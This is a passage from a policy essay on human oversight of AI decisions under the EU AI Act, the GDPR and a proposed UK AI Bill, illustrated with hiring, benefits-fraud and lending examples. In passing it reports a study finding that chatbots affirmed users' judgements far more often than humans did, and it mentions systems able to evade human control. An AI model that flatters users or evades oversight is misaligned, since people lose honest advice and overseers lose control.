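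Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. The meaning of a safe state is fairly obvious for a robot arm. A hiring tool is in a safe state only if no queued rejections are sent after it stops, the applications remain intact and someone has time to read them. A stop button is therefore of little use to an employer who has dismissed everyone able to do the work without the tool.

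Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage against a database. Here the Act returns to requiring human approval in advance, so the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks improves on the kind of double sign-off that Uber relied on, because a second checker who works alone cannot simply agree with the first.

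EU and national lawmakers may drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can end in arrest or deportation, yet a stadium that lawfully scans the crowd for banned fans would still need two checkers. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 separately bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

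### What the employer has to do

A recruiter with an excellent screen may still lack the authority to act on what she sees. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A trainee who needs a manager's signature to move anyone up the list has no useful authority. The article does not define "support" or mention time, which most recruiters would probably ask for first.

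The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, check that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This is a second stop button, and it belongs to the organisation. Before using such a tool on its own workforce, an employer must inform the workers and their representatives, and it must tell applicants that a high-risk system is assessing them. (Other articles provide for rights impact assessments by some deployers, consent to real-world tests and a right to an explanation.)

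*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes a common misconception about Article 26: "That is the vendor's job". This is based on the experience of one adviser to deployers, not a survey. The mistake is understandable because Article 14 makes the vendor responsible for designing oversight, but a vendor cannot give a recruiter the authority to go against her own manager's preferences.

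A broader duty covers every organisation that provides or deploys AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. From February 2025, Article 4 required these organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The EU softened this duty in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the part of the Digital Omnibus package that deals with AI. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

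An employer could probably comply by offering a short course, regardless of what the recruiter learned from it. Article 26 separately requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, but it is not yet in force. If it were, the change would matter little for those systems.

### When the rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the two articles will apply from 2 August 2028. Their wording did not change. Of these rules on overseers' skills, only the softened literacy duty binds the warehouse employer until December 2027.

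Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing current in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. That cannot be right, because a footnote in the European Union's published text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The briefing may have the wrong month. The Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

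An exemption for older systems further weakens the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the preamble extends this exemption to every copy of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years, and neither the company nor the employers would have any obligations under Articles 14 and 26 as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as significant.

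### The missing standards

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that *harmonised standards* translate legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without these standards, the company behind the hiring tool has to decide for itself what effective oversight means, and a regulator may disagree.

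In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards for high-risk systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. In October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure that lets them publish a draft without a formal vote if the public enquiry on it goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this procedure "exceptional and temporary". A year later they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on providers' quality management.

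The standard on human oversight was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry open until 7 October. Its table of contents is more concrete than Article 14. It has headings on how quickly a person must react, on cases where no one could intervene in real time, and on overseers who have too much to watch. It also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state. Another heading covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the Act's mention of awareness of that bias.

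Even a finished standard would mainly help providers. The employer still lacks guidance on how many applications one recruiter can responsibly oversee, or how much training she needs. The 2026 regulation required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but set no date for them.

Providers now know when they must comply, but the standards that would help them do so may not be complete by then. The Commission had proposed to apply the rules only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available, followed by a transition of 6 or 12 months. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Parliament and the Council both rejected this condition and chose fixed dates.

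### A prepared overseer or a necessary click

Baum and Laux suggest that Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they prefer a well-prepared overseer who can stop the system to a bored one who must approve its decisions. A person whose approval the process requires is part of that process. If she also has to check it, she is checking something she runs herself, which creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely. An overseer outside the process has more distance from it. She is also useful when she doesn't intervene, because applicants can put some trust in a ranking that she has examined and would have stopped if it were wrong.

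This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a good overseer against a bad gatekeeper. A well-prepared recruiter who had time to read all 900 applications might protect applicants better than either. Overseeing from outside also has a drawback, which Baum and Laux acknowledge, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The overseer has to stay alert without the engagement of doing the work herself, and she gets less practice at it.

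The distance between a supervisor and the system can also shrink over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of danger has come to match the system's models after long use. She can still override an alert, but her judgement is no longer fully independent. Similarly, after three years of seeing the tool's scores, the recruiter may think of a promising applicant as the kind the tool tends to rank highest.

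The recruiter using the hiring tool holds both positions, so there is no clean choice between them. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem and suggest two ways to reduce it. One is to add overseers at other levels, such as a personnel manager who studies the pattern of low rankings each month and an auditor who checks compliance with the law. The other is to design the software to reveal disagreement, for instance by having the recruiter rate some applications before she sees their scores.

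A monthly review comes too late for the people the tool rejected that month and can only improve later rankings. Baum and Laux care most about whether someone can step in before a decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the employer held every rejection for a week while the recruiter read a sample, even a slow check could save an applicant. The employer's decision process must also satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact and both can apply to the same ranking.

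### Undefined words and heavy duties

Critics object that the Act's central terms have no definite meaning. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen pointed out in *Trustworthy AI* in 2023 that the draft Act did not explain when a system counts as understandable, when an output is interpretable, or when a person should override an output. The final text still doesn't explain these things. They also saw nothing in the oversight rules that makes good decisions more likely, because a person can be wrong to trust a machine or to overrule it.

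Laws often use open terms, which partly answers the objection. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" to both surgeons and lorry drivers without a single formula, and one definition of "understand" would hardly suit both a surgical robot and a hiring tool. Some of the abilities in Article 14 are also definite enough to check quickly, such as whether the recruiter can move an applicant up the list. The vagueness is mostly in the abilities that concern her state of mind, such as remaining aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see difficulties in enforcing that requirement, and it is hard to imagine how an inspector would prove that a provider had failed to enable her to remain aware of the bias.

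"Effective" is more promising because it can be measured. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of how well oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the hiring tool has an override button and that the manual mentions automation bias. In a trial, testers could slip twenty wrongly ranked applications into the pile and count how many the recruiter caught. Slosser and colleagues propose a related method, in which human and automated decisions are made in parallel with some blinding. An employer could have people read some applications without seeing the scores, then compare the results.

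Neither method establishes what result is good enough. If the recruiter catches twelve of the twenty, the Act provides no standard for judging whether her oversight is effective. Regulators could still set a minimum for each kind of use, as they do for other risks that nobody can eliminate. The objection therefore describes the law today correctly, but it gives no reason to abandon the approach.

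Others, including Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complain that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo adds that the changes of 2026 were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, lawmakers concede that compliance was more burdensome than expected, but they blame late standards and late preparations in the member states rather than the duties themselves.

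The duties are more flexible than this complaint suggests. Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources, and smaller providers may file simpler documentation. Competent oversight will be expensive for an employer with 900 applications and nobody who can tell when the ranking has gone wrong, but the requirement exists because of such employers. The complaint is stronger for a firm that would have used the tool carefully anyway, because that firm must pay for training and records in advance, with no standard to show when it has done enough.

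## The view that institutions must keep control

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act govern how a recruiter oversees a ranking tool that the employer has already chosen. They leave the employer to decide whether software should rank people at all. For those who want institutions to keep control, that decision matters most. They want public bodies to make it, or at least review it, before any recruiter uses the tool. The 2019 guidelines called the power to make this decision "human-in-command".

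### What one reviewer cannot see

Imagine a benefits office that pays 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are cheating. It buys software that flags 80 per cent of the cheats and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the honest claimants. The office then has 800 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so about 86 of every 100 people flagged have done nothing wrong. (The figures are invented, but any search for something rare turns out like this unless the software makes very few mistakes.)

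An officer who reviews the flags can only clear the claimant whose file she is reading. She cannot tell from a single file that most flags are wrong, or that they fall mainly on one district. She also had no say in the threshold. A stricter threshold would spare thousands of honest people an investigation but let more cheats through, and it is a political question how many innocent people an office may investigate for each guilty one it finds. Here the ratio is about six to one, and an engineer at the software company may have chosen it. The officer also cannot use an override button to object to the office searching bank records at all.

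A legislature, a regulator or the head of the agency can order a trial, compare error rates between districts, change the threshold or refuse to buy the system, none of which she can do. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, argues in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that public-sector AI needs a dedicated authority because one system can harm many people at once.

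### Green's survey of oversight policies

Governments have mostly relied on the human reviewer instead. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others state that officials may depart from a score, or call for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that their drafters had not examined whether this is true.

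Green calls the assumption unfounded because research suggests that people mostly cannot do the job. In experiments they have followed bad advice from software, rejected good advice, and misjudged how accurate predictions were. The assignment itself is also difficult. An agency usually brings in an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green told the Financial Times, in remarks that the Ford School (2025) at the University of Michigan reproduced, that overseers also have many cases and tight schedules. However, results differ between tasks, and researchers still dispute how strong these biases are.

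The other half of Green's argument would still hold if reviewers were somewhat better. An oversight policy makes a doubtful system easier to adopt, because the agency can promise that a person will check it. When the system does harm, the supplier can say that the official made the decision, and the agency can say that it had a safeguard. If the agency had admitted that nobody could check the system's flags, people would at least have asked whether to use it.

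Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe the same habit in commerce and research, where writers reassure readers by mentioning a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does. They adapt the term "humanwashing" from "greenwashing". The habit persists in government too. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default answer in US public-sector policy, though some new state laws also require impact assessments.

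Green's alternative has two stages. The benefits office would first have to justify in writing the use of an algorithm in this decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. If no such evidence exists, it would have to run experiments in which officers and software handle cases together. The public would then review the justification, and the office could adopt the software only after democratic approval. An office whose trial showed that officers missed most of the software's wrong flags could no longer cite those officers as a safeguard. The burden of proof would move from the claimant, who today has to show that the system failed, to the agency that wants to use it.

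This is clearly better than an untested promise, but a public vote does little to protect people the public dislikes. Voters might approve a harsh search for benefit fraud, since few of them would expect to be flagged. Human rights exist partly to limit what majorities may approve, so the approving body would have to apply a test of necessity and proportionality, like UNESCO's, as well as count opinions.

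### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the position in which a badly designed system puts its operator. The person nearest to a failure takes the blame for it, despite having little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

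A crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the description fairly well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators faulted the driver, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The metaphor fits imperfectly because the driver did do something wrong, but only the driver was convicted of a crime.

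Reviewers are easily blamed partly because organisations seldom decide what reviewers are for. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises a 2023 article by Rebecca Crootof and co-authors, who found that people in such systems fill different roles. In the benefits office, an officer in a corrective role would catch wrong flags, one in a justificatory role would give claimants reasons, and one in an accountability role would answer for the result. An officer could also serve as friction, slowing the process down, or as an interface, helping claimants deal with it. These roles conflict. A manager who counts closed files will think an officer meant to slow things down is performing poorly, and an officer who answers for the result needs a power over it that an interface does not. Only the institution can decide which role the officer has and give her the means to fill it.

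### Distrust as a design principle

Johann Laux, who later worked with Baum on the definitions of gate and switch, assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. Some lack competence, and others have bad incentives, such as an auditor hoping to be rehired by the software company it audits. Laux's answer, *institutionalised distrust*, comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka had observed that citizens can trust a democracy because it is organised around distrust of officials, with elections, courts and limited terms of office.

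Laux derives six principles for the oversight of AI from this: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. They apply to people who help make a decision, such as the benefits officer, and to people who check it afterwards, such as an auditor. Periodical mandates would rotate auditors before they grow too close to the companies they inspect. Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to decide the outcome, which is one reason for having juries.

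Laux accepts that the principles can work against one another. An auditor who rotates out after two years takes knowledge of the system with them, so rotation needs to be paired with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them. Laux also doubts that two people are enough to gain much from pooling their judgements, which counts against the AI Act's two-person check on face recognition if the check was meant to improve judgement. Laux is sympathetic to Green's proposal but warns against false certainty. An agency can count deaths and injuries in a trial, but it can't measure whether oversight has kept a system fair until people agree on what fairness requires.

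Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, objects to treating oversight as a matter between one person and one machine, as Article 14 and most of these proposals do. Drawing on organisational research by Pakarinen and Huising, Banks argues that expertise arises from dealings between people and is not a stock of knowledge that a professional has. On this view, oversight depends on how the users of a system deal with one another, with its developers and with the people they make decisions about.

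An officer in the benefits office who is unsure about a file might once have asked a colleague. A precise-looking risk score gives her less reason to ask, and over the years she and her colleagues learn less from each other. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. The study was about chatbots, and it doesn't establish that officials with risk scores stop consulting their colleagues. But the hypothesis is plausible, and an agency could act on it cheaply. It could set aside time for officers to discuss doubtful flags, and let them tell the software's developers which data fields are unreliable so that the developers can address the problem.

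### Rights impact assessments

The main way to exercise judgement early is to assess how a system will affect people's rights. In the Council of Europe's *Ensure human rights in the era of AI and unleash its potential*, Dunja Mijatović, then its human rights commissioner, urged states to assess these risks before using a system and complained that their approach had been inconsistent.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out such an assessment. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that the duty applies to public authorities that use high-risk systems, private bodies that provide public services, and organisations that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The benefits office and the bank must therefore carry out an assessment. The warehouse employer does not have to,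 although its tool may reject 840 people without anyone reading their applications. The duty begins in December 2027, as do those in Articles 14 and 26.

The benefits office must describe the procedures in which it will use the software, and for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the software is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer, using what the provider has disclosed. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the office will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The office must do all this before it first uses the software. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, but must update its answers when the facts change. The preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but the article doesn't require it.

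The office then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard questionnaire. It doesn't need the authority's approval, so it can switch the software on without waiting for a reply. Article 27 also doesn't require the office to drop a system whose assessment came out badly. Public authorities must put a summary of the assessment in an EU database, although the entries for policing and migration are not public. These rules roughly match the written half of Green's proposal, but they don't give the public the power to refuse a system.

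HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024, is a broader but non-binding method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any public body or company may use it. Assessors first study the context in which the system will operate and make an initial judgement on whether AI suits the problem. They then consult the people the system may affect. Next, they estimate how severe each possible harm is, how many people it would reach, whether it could be undone and how likely it is. Finally, they write a plan to avoid or reduce the harms and to compensate for those that remain, and they revisit the assessment as the system changes.

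The question about reversibility would be uncomfortable for the benefits office, which can repay a wrongly stopped benefit but cannot undo an eviction that followed. However, HUDERIA leaves the organisation to act on the answer, and no outside body receives the result unless a state decides that one should. Once in force, the Framework Convention will oblige states to have some system for managing such risks, though not necessarily HUDERIA, and to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

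### The UK committee's call for prior approval

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed the power to refuse that both tools lack. It has twelve members from the two Houses and several parties. For its inquiry, the committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. The special adviser was Karen Yeung, who in 2019 had called for external oversight with real powers.

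The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick, the committee reasoned that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

Most of the report is about what happens before a reviewer sees anything. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that the UK laws that could apply to AI apply mainly at deployment, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. Developers give the government's AI Security Institute access voluntarily. The committee also found that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. For example, a small council that buys fraud software can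 end up bearing liability in place of the company that made it.

The committee wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. Everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have due diligence duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. The committee would also ban some uses, including software that infers emotions, and very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. Prior approval would go further than the AI Act, under which providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. However, the committee did not draft clauses, and the strictness of the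 approval depends almost entirely on their wording.

In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. Its reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. On 17 November ten organisations and experts complained to the prime minister that no reply had appeared, in a *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that Open Rights Group published on 1 December. Pressure from within Parliament has grown. On 18 November another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists safety evidence before release and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

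### Paperwork, delay and distance

An impact assessment might go wrong if the benefits office has already chosen its supplier and a junior official fills in the questionnaire, writing under "human oversight" that an officer will review each flag. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that human review breeds a "compliance culture" in which companies reduce harms but never stop them, and assessments could easily do the same. Green's demand for evidence partly addresses this, because it is harder to explain away a trial in which officers missed most of the wrong flags than to fill in a blank box. Publication also helps. But an agency probably won't take an assessment seriously unless it can lead to the system being rejected, and Article 27 does not provide for that.

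Giving a regulator that power slows the process. The committee acknowledges that AI is developing so fast that governments risk being left behind, and the EU has been late with its standards. Delay also harms people, such as claimants whom a better system would have paid correctly. To limit it, the committee would reserve prior approval for high-risk systems and put only broad principles in statute, with the detail in codes that regulators can revise more quickly. That seems adequate for a benefits office, which can usually wait six months, but less so for software that changes every week, because the regulator will have approved a version that no longer exists. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the UN human rights office wants states to carry out continuous due diligence throughout a system's life. Continuous checks cost more, and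 regulators would need staff who can do them.

Distance from the individual case is harder to overcome. The officials who approve the fraud software will never meet the claimant whose bank balance looked suspicious because she was holding money for her sister's funeral. Defenders of a human decision think someone ought to judge her particular case, even if the software has a low error rate across 100,000 people.

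In a hearing reported by Computer Weekly, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines and said that no developed country would dream of being without a medicines regulator. She was arguing for a regulator, but her comparison also suggests a reply to the objection that regulators are too distant from the people affected. A medicines regulator never meets the patient. It decides which drugs doctors may prescribe, and the doctor decides whether a particular patient should have one. Approval of the fraud software could work in the same way, leaving the officer with fewer wrong flags and more time to consider each one.

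The reply is incomplete because a patient normally knows that she is taking a drug and can tell the doctor when it makes her ill, whereas the claimant may not know that software flagged her. Even if a regulator has tested the system carefully, she can't explain the funeral money until somebody tells her why her payments stopped.

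## The view that the people affected must be informed and free to refuse

In the benefits office, only the claimant knew about her sister's funeral. The software had her bank balance, and the officer saw only a flag. Some people conclude that the claimant's judgement deserves more weight than the officer's or the regulator's, partly because she knows things they don't, but mainly because her rent goes unpaid if they are wrong. On this view, AI is subordinate to human judgement only when the people it affects know about it and are free to refuse it.

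The freedom to refuse needs limits, since otherwise everyone affected would have a veto. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called individuals sovereign over their own bodies and minds, but only in matters that mainly concern themselves. A loan also concerns the bank, so an applicant can't demand the money and refuse any check on whether she will repay it. She can reasonably claim a say in how the bank checks, including the option of having a person read her application. A hospital patient can claim a greater say because the decision concerns her own body.

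### Medical consent applied to software

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent the first condition of research on human beings. Medical ethicists usually divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, free choice and capacity.

A surgeon discloses what an operation is for, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. A bank could do much the same for its credit-scoring software, but it could only estimate how often the software wrongly turns people down, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Disclosure is harder still for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't list in advance what people will use it for.

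People can give informed consent to the use of AI even though nobody fully understands how a large neural network arrives at its output. Patients consent to general anaesthesia although researchers still dispute how it works, because understanding what may happen to them matters much more than understanding the mechanism. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, by Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, reports a similar conclusion from a workshop of 14 academics, who thought that trust in medical AI depends on giving users meaningful information and on balancing knowledge with acceptable uncertainty.

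Free choice requires an acceptable alternative. A patient can usually decline an operation or ask for another surgeon, but a borrower has no such choice if every lender in the country buys credit scores from the same agency, however well the agency explains them.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question, which an unconscious patient lacks. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on such a patient's own writings to predict which treatment the patient would have chosen. Relatives often guess this wrongly, so the prediction might serve the patient better than their guesses would. But it would be odd to call the prediction consent unless the patient had agreed to the arrangement while they had capacity.

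### The GDPR's conditions

The GDPR, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes. *Specific* means that an applicant who agrees to a credit check has not agreed to let the bank pass her data to advertisers. *Unambiguous* means that she must actively agree, and the CJEU held in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count. Consent is not *freely given* if she can't refuse without suffering for it. The bank must be able to prove that she consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

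Explicit consent, for instance in a signed statement, is also one of the grounds on which Article 22 lets a bank leave the whole decision to software. A loan applicant can therefore choose to have no human decide her case, which the strictest reading of the principle would rule out, although she can still ask for a human decision afterwards. Anyone who puts the affected person's judgement first should accept this. She may prefer an answer in seconds to an interview with a loan officer who dislikes her accent, and forcing her to see the officer would put somebody else's idea of her dignity ahead of her own.

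Whether a loan applicant's consent is free depends on what the bank offers people who decline. She probably has a choice if a loan officer will decide her application within a week on the same terms, but she has none if declining ends the application. Withdrawing consent after the bank refuses the loan achieves little, because it doesn't affect processing that has already happened, so at that point she needs a way to challenge the decision.

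### Consent to a test

The AI Act requires informed consent mainly when a company tests a high-risk system on real people before selling it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* allows such tests if they follow a plan. According to the preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, consent is required because of how the tests may affect individuals.

Suppose the maker of the hiring tool wants to test it on the warehouse's 900 applicants. Under Article 61, the company must first tell each applicant what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. It must explain that they can refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment, and tell them how to ask for the tool's output to be reversed or disregarded. It must also give them contact details and the test's EU-wide identification number. The company has to date and document each consent and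 give the applicant a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

These are close to the rights of a patient in a drug trial, but they end with the test. Once the tool is on the market, the employer only has to tell applicants that it is in use. Applicants can therefore refuse to be ranked by it during testing, but not afterwards. This would make sense if testing had shown the tool to be safe, as a trial does for a medicine. But for most hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance, so applicants have less reason to be reassured than patients taking an approved medicine.

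### Whether a doctor must mention the software

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Many American states use a similar test. Under such a test, whether a doctor must mention that software read a scan depends largely on whether patients would care.

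Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite US surveys in which 60 per cent of adults were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI and 63 per cent clearly wanted to know when it was used in their care. The surveys asked about AI in general, and people might answer differently about a particular scan reader with a known error rate. Mello, Char and Xu also point out that doctors have used software to read electrocardiograms for decades without mentioning it. They suggest that hospitals decide what to disclose based on how much physical harm an error could do and whether patients could act on the information. That seems sensible, but under the second criterion a hospital that offers no alternative to its software would have less reason to mention it.

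Some American states have passed disclosure laws without waiting for the courts. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A broader Texas law, in effect since January 2026, covers AI used in treatment and requires disclosure by the day of treatment, except in emergencies. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label clinical messages written by generative AI and to tell patients how to reach a human. However, the label isn't required if a licensed professional has read the message first, so if the professional only skims it, the patient gets an unlabelled message that nobody has properly checked.

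### Employers, schools and benefits offices

Consent is weakest when the person giving it depends on whoever is asking for it. In 2019 a school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils, with their guardians' consent. The Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality anyway, because it judged that pupils depend too heavily on their school for the consent to be free. That year the Greek authority fined the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 for relying on its employees' consent to process their data.

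A warehouse applicant who objects to the ranking tool looks difficult before anyone has met her. A benefits claimant is worse off because she can't take her claim elsewhere. The GDPR's preamble accordingly treats consent given to a public authority as unlikely to be free. In practice, employers and authorities rely on other legal grounds and don't ask for consent. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that automated decisions no longer require individual consent under the Data (Use and Access) Act, and that informing people is not enough.

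Workers who could not safely refuse alone can sometimes refuse together. A German employer, for example, needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Workers can also demand to see their data, as Uber drivers did to defend their employment rights. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study's conclusion that the European Commission's planned changes to the GDPR would weaken such rights. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states want to make it easier for companies to turn down unfounded or excessive requests for data, though how much easier is not yet clear.

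Louise Hooper, a barrister, offered the committee a rough substitute for consent in public services. She said governments should try AI first on people with the power to complain, such as tax avoiders and companies in the commercial courts. If the system works for them, there might be a case for using it on benefits claimants. This wouldn't make a claimant's consent free, but the system would first be tested on people able to object.

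### Personal data as training material

Someone whose old forum posts help to train a language model usually never finds out. Instead of asking for consent, developers rely on another legal ground in the GDPR, *legitimate interest*. It lets an organisation use personal data without consent, provided the organisation has a lawful aim, needs the data for that aim, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people may object, but they have to raise the objection themselves.

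The European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI training in some cases. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused, in a summary ruling, to stop Meta from training on the public posts of its adult users. The court gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing the rule into the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the rule as covering both the training and the operation of AI, under certain conditions. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the member states explicitly opposed the new article, although the EU's data protection authorities were willing to accept it with safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’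 EU simplification package draft says* that a draft of 21 May brought the idea back. The position that the governments adopted in October keeps it as Article 88bis.

The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it objects that companies would not have to ask anyone, that the article covers people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing. Those objections are fair. The group's claim that the article would automatically put companies' interests above users' rights is doubtful because, as Cornelißen explains, the text refers to the existing ground, which includes the balancing test. Still, a court might take a special article on AI as a hint to give companies' interests more weight.

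Sensitive data, such as health records, would get more protection. Under the governments' text, developers could not deliberately collect it for training and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The case against requiring consent is mostly practical. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the law firm Noerr, calls reliance on consent for AI training barely workable. This is hard to dispute for text collected from the open web, since a developer would have to find and ask millions of people. Refusals could also skew the data. If older people refused more often, the model might serve them worse. But a company that wants to train on its own users' posts cannot argue that asking is impractical, because it can easily ask them on screen.

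A right to object is a weak substitute for being asked. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution once a model has learned from it. It can also be hard for people to prove that their data was used at all. In a pending Illinois case about facial data, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Only the company has the records that would settle the matter, so the plaintiffs depend on it to tell them whether their photos were used.

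### What a refused borrower can still demand

If an online bank's software turns down an application for an €8,000 car loan, the applicant is still legally entitled to notice, an explanation, a hearing and an appeal, even if she never had a real choice about the software.

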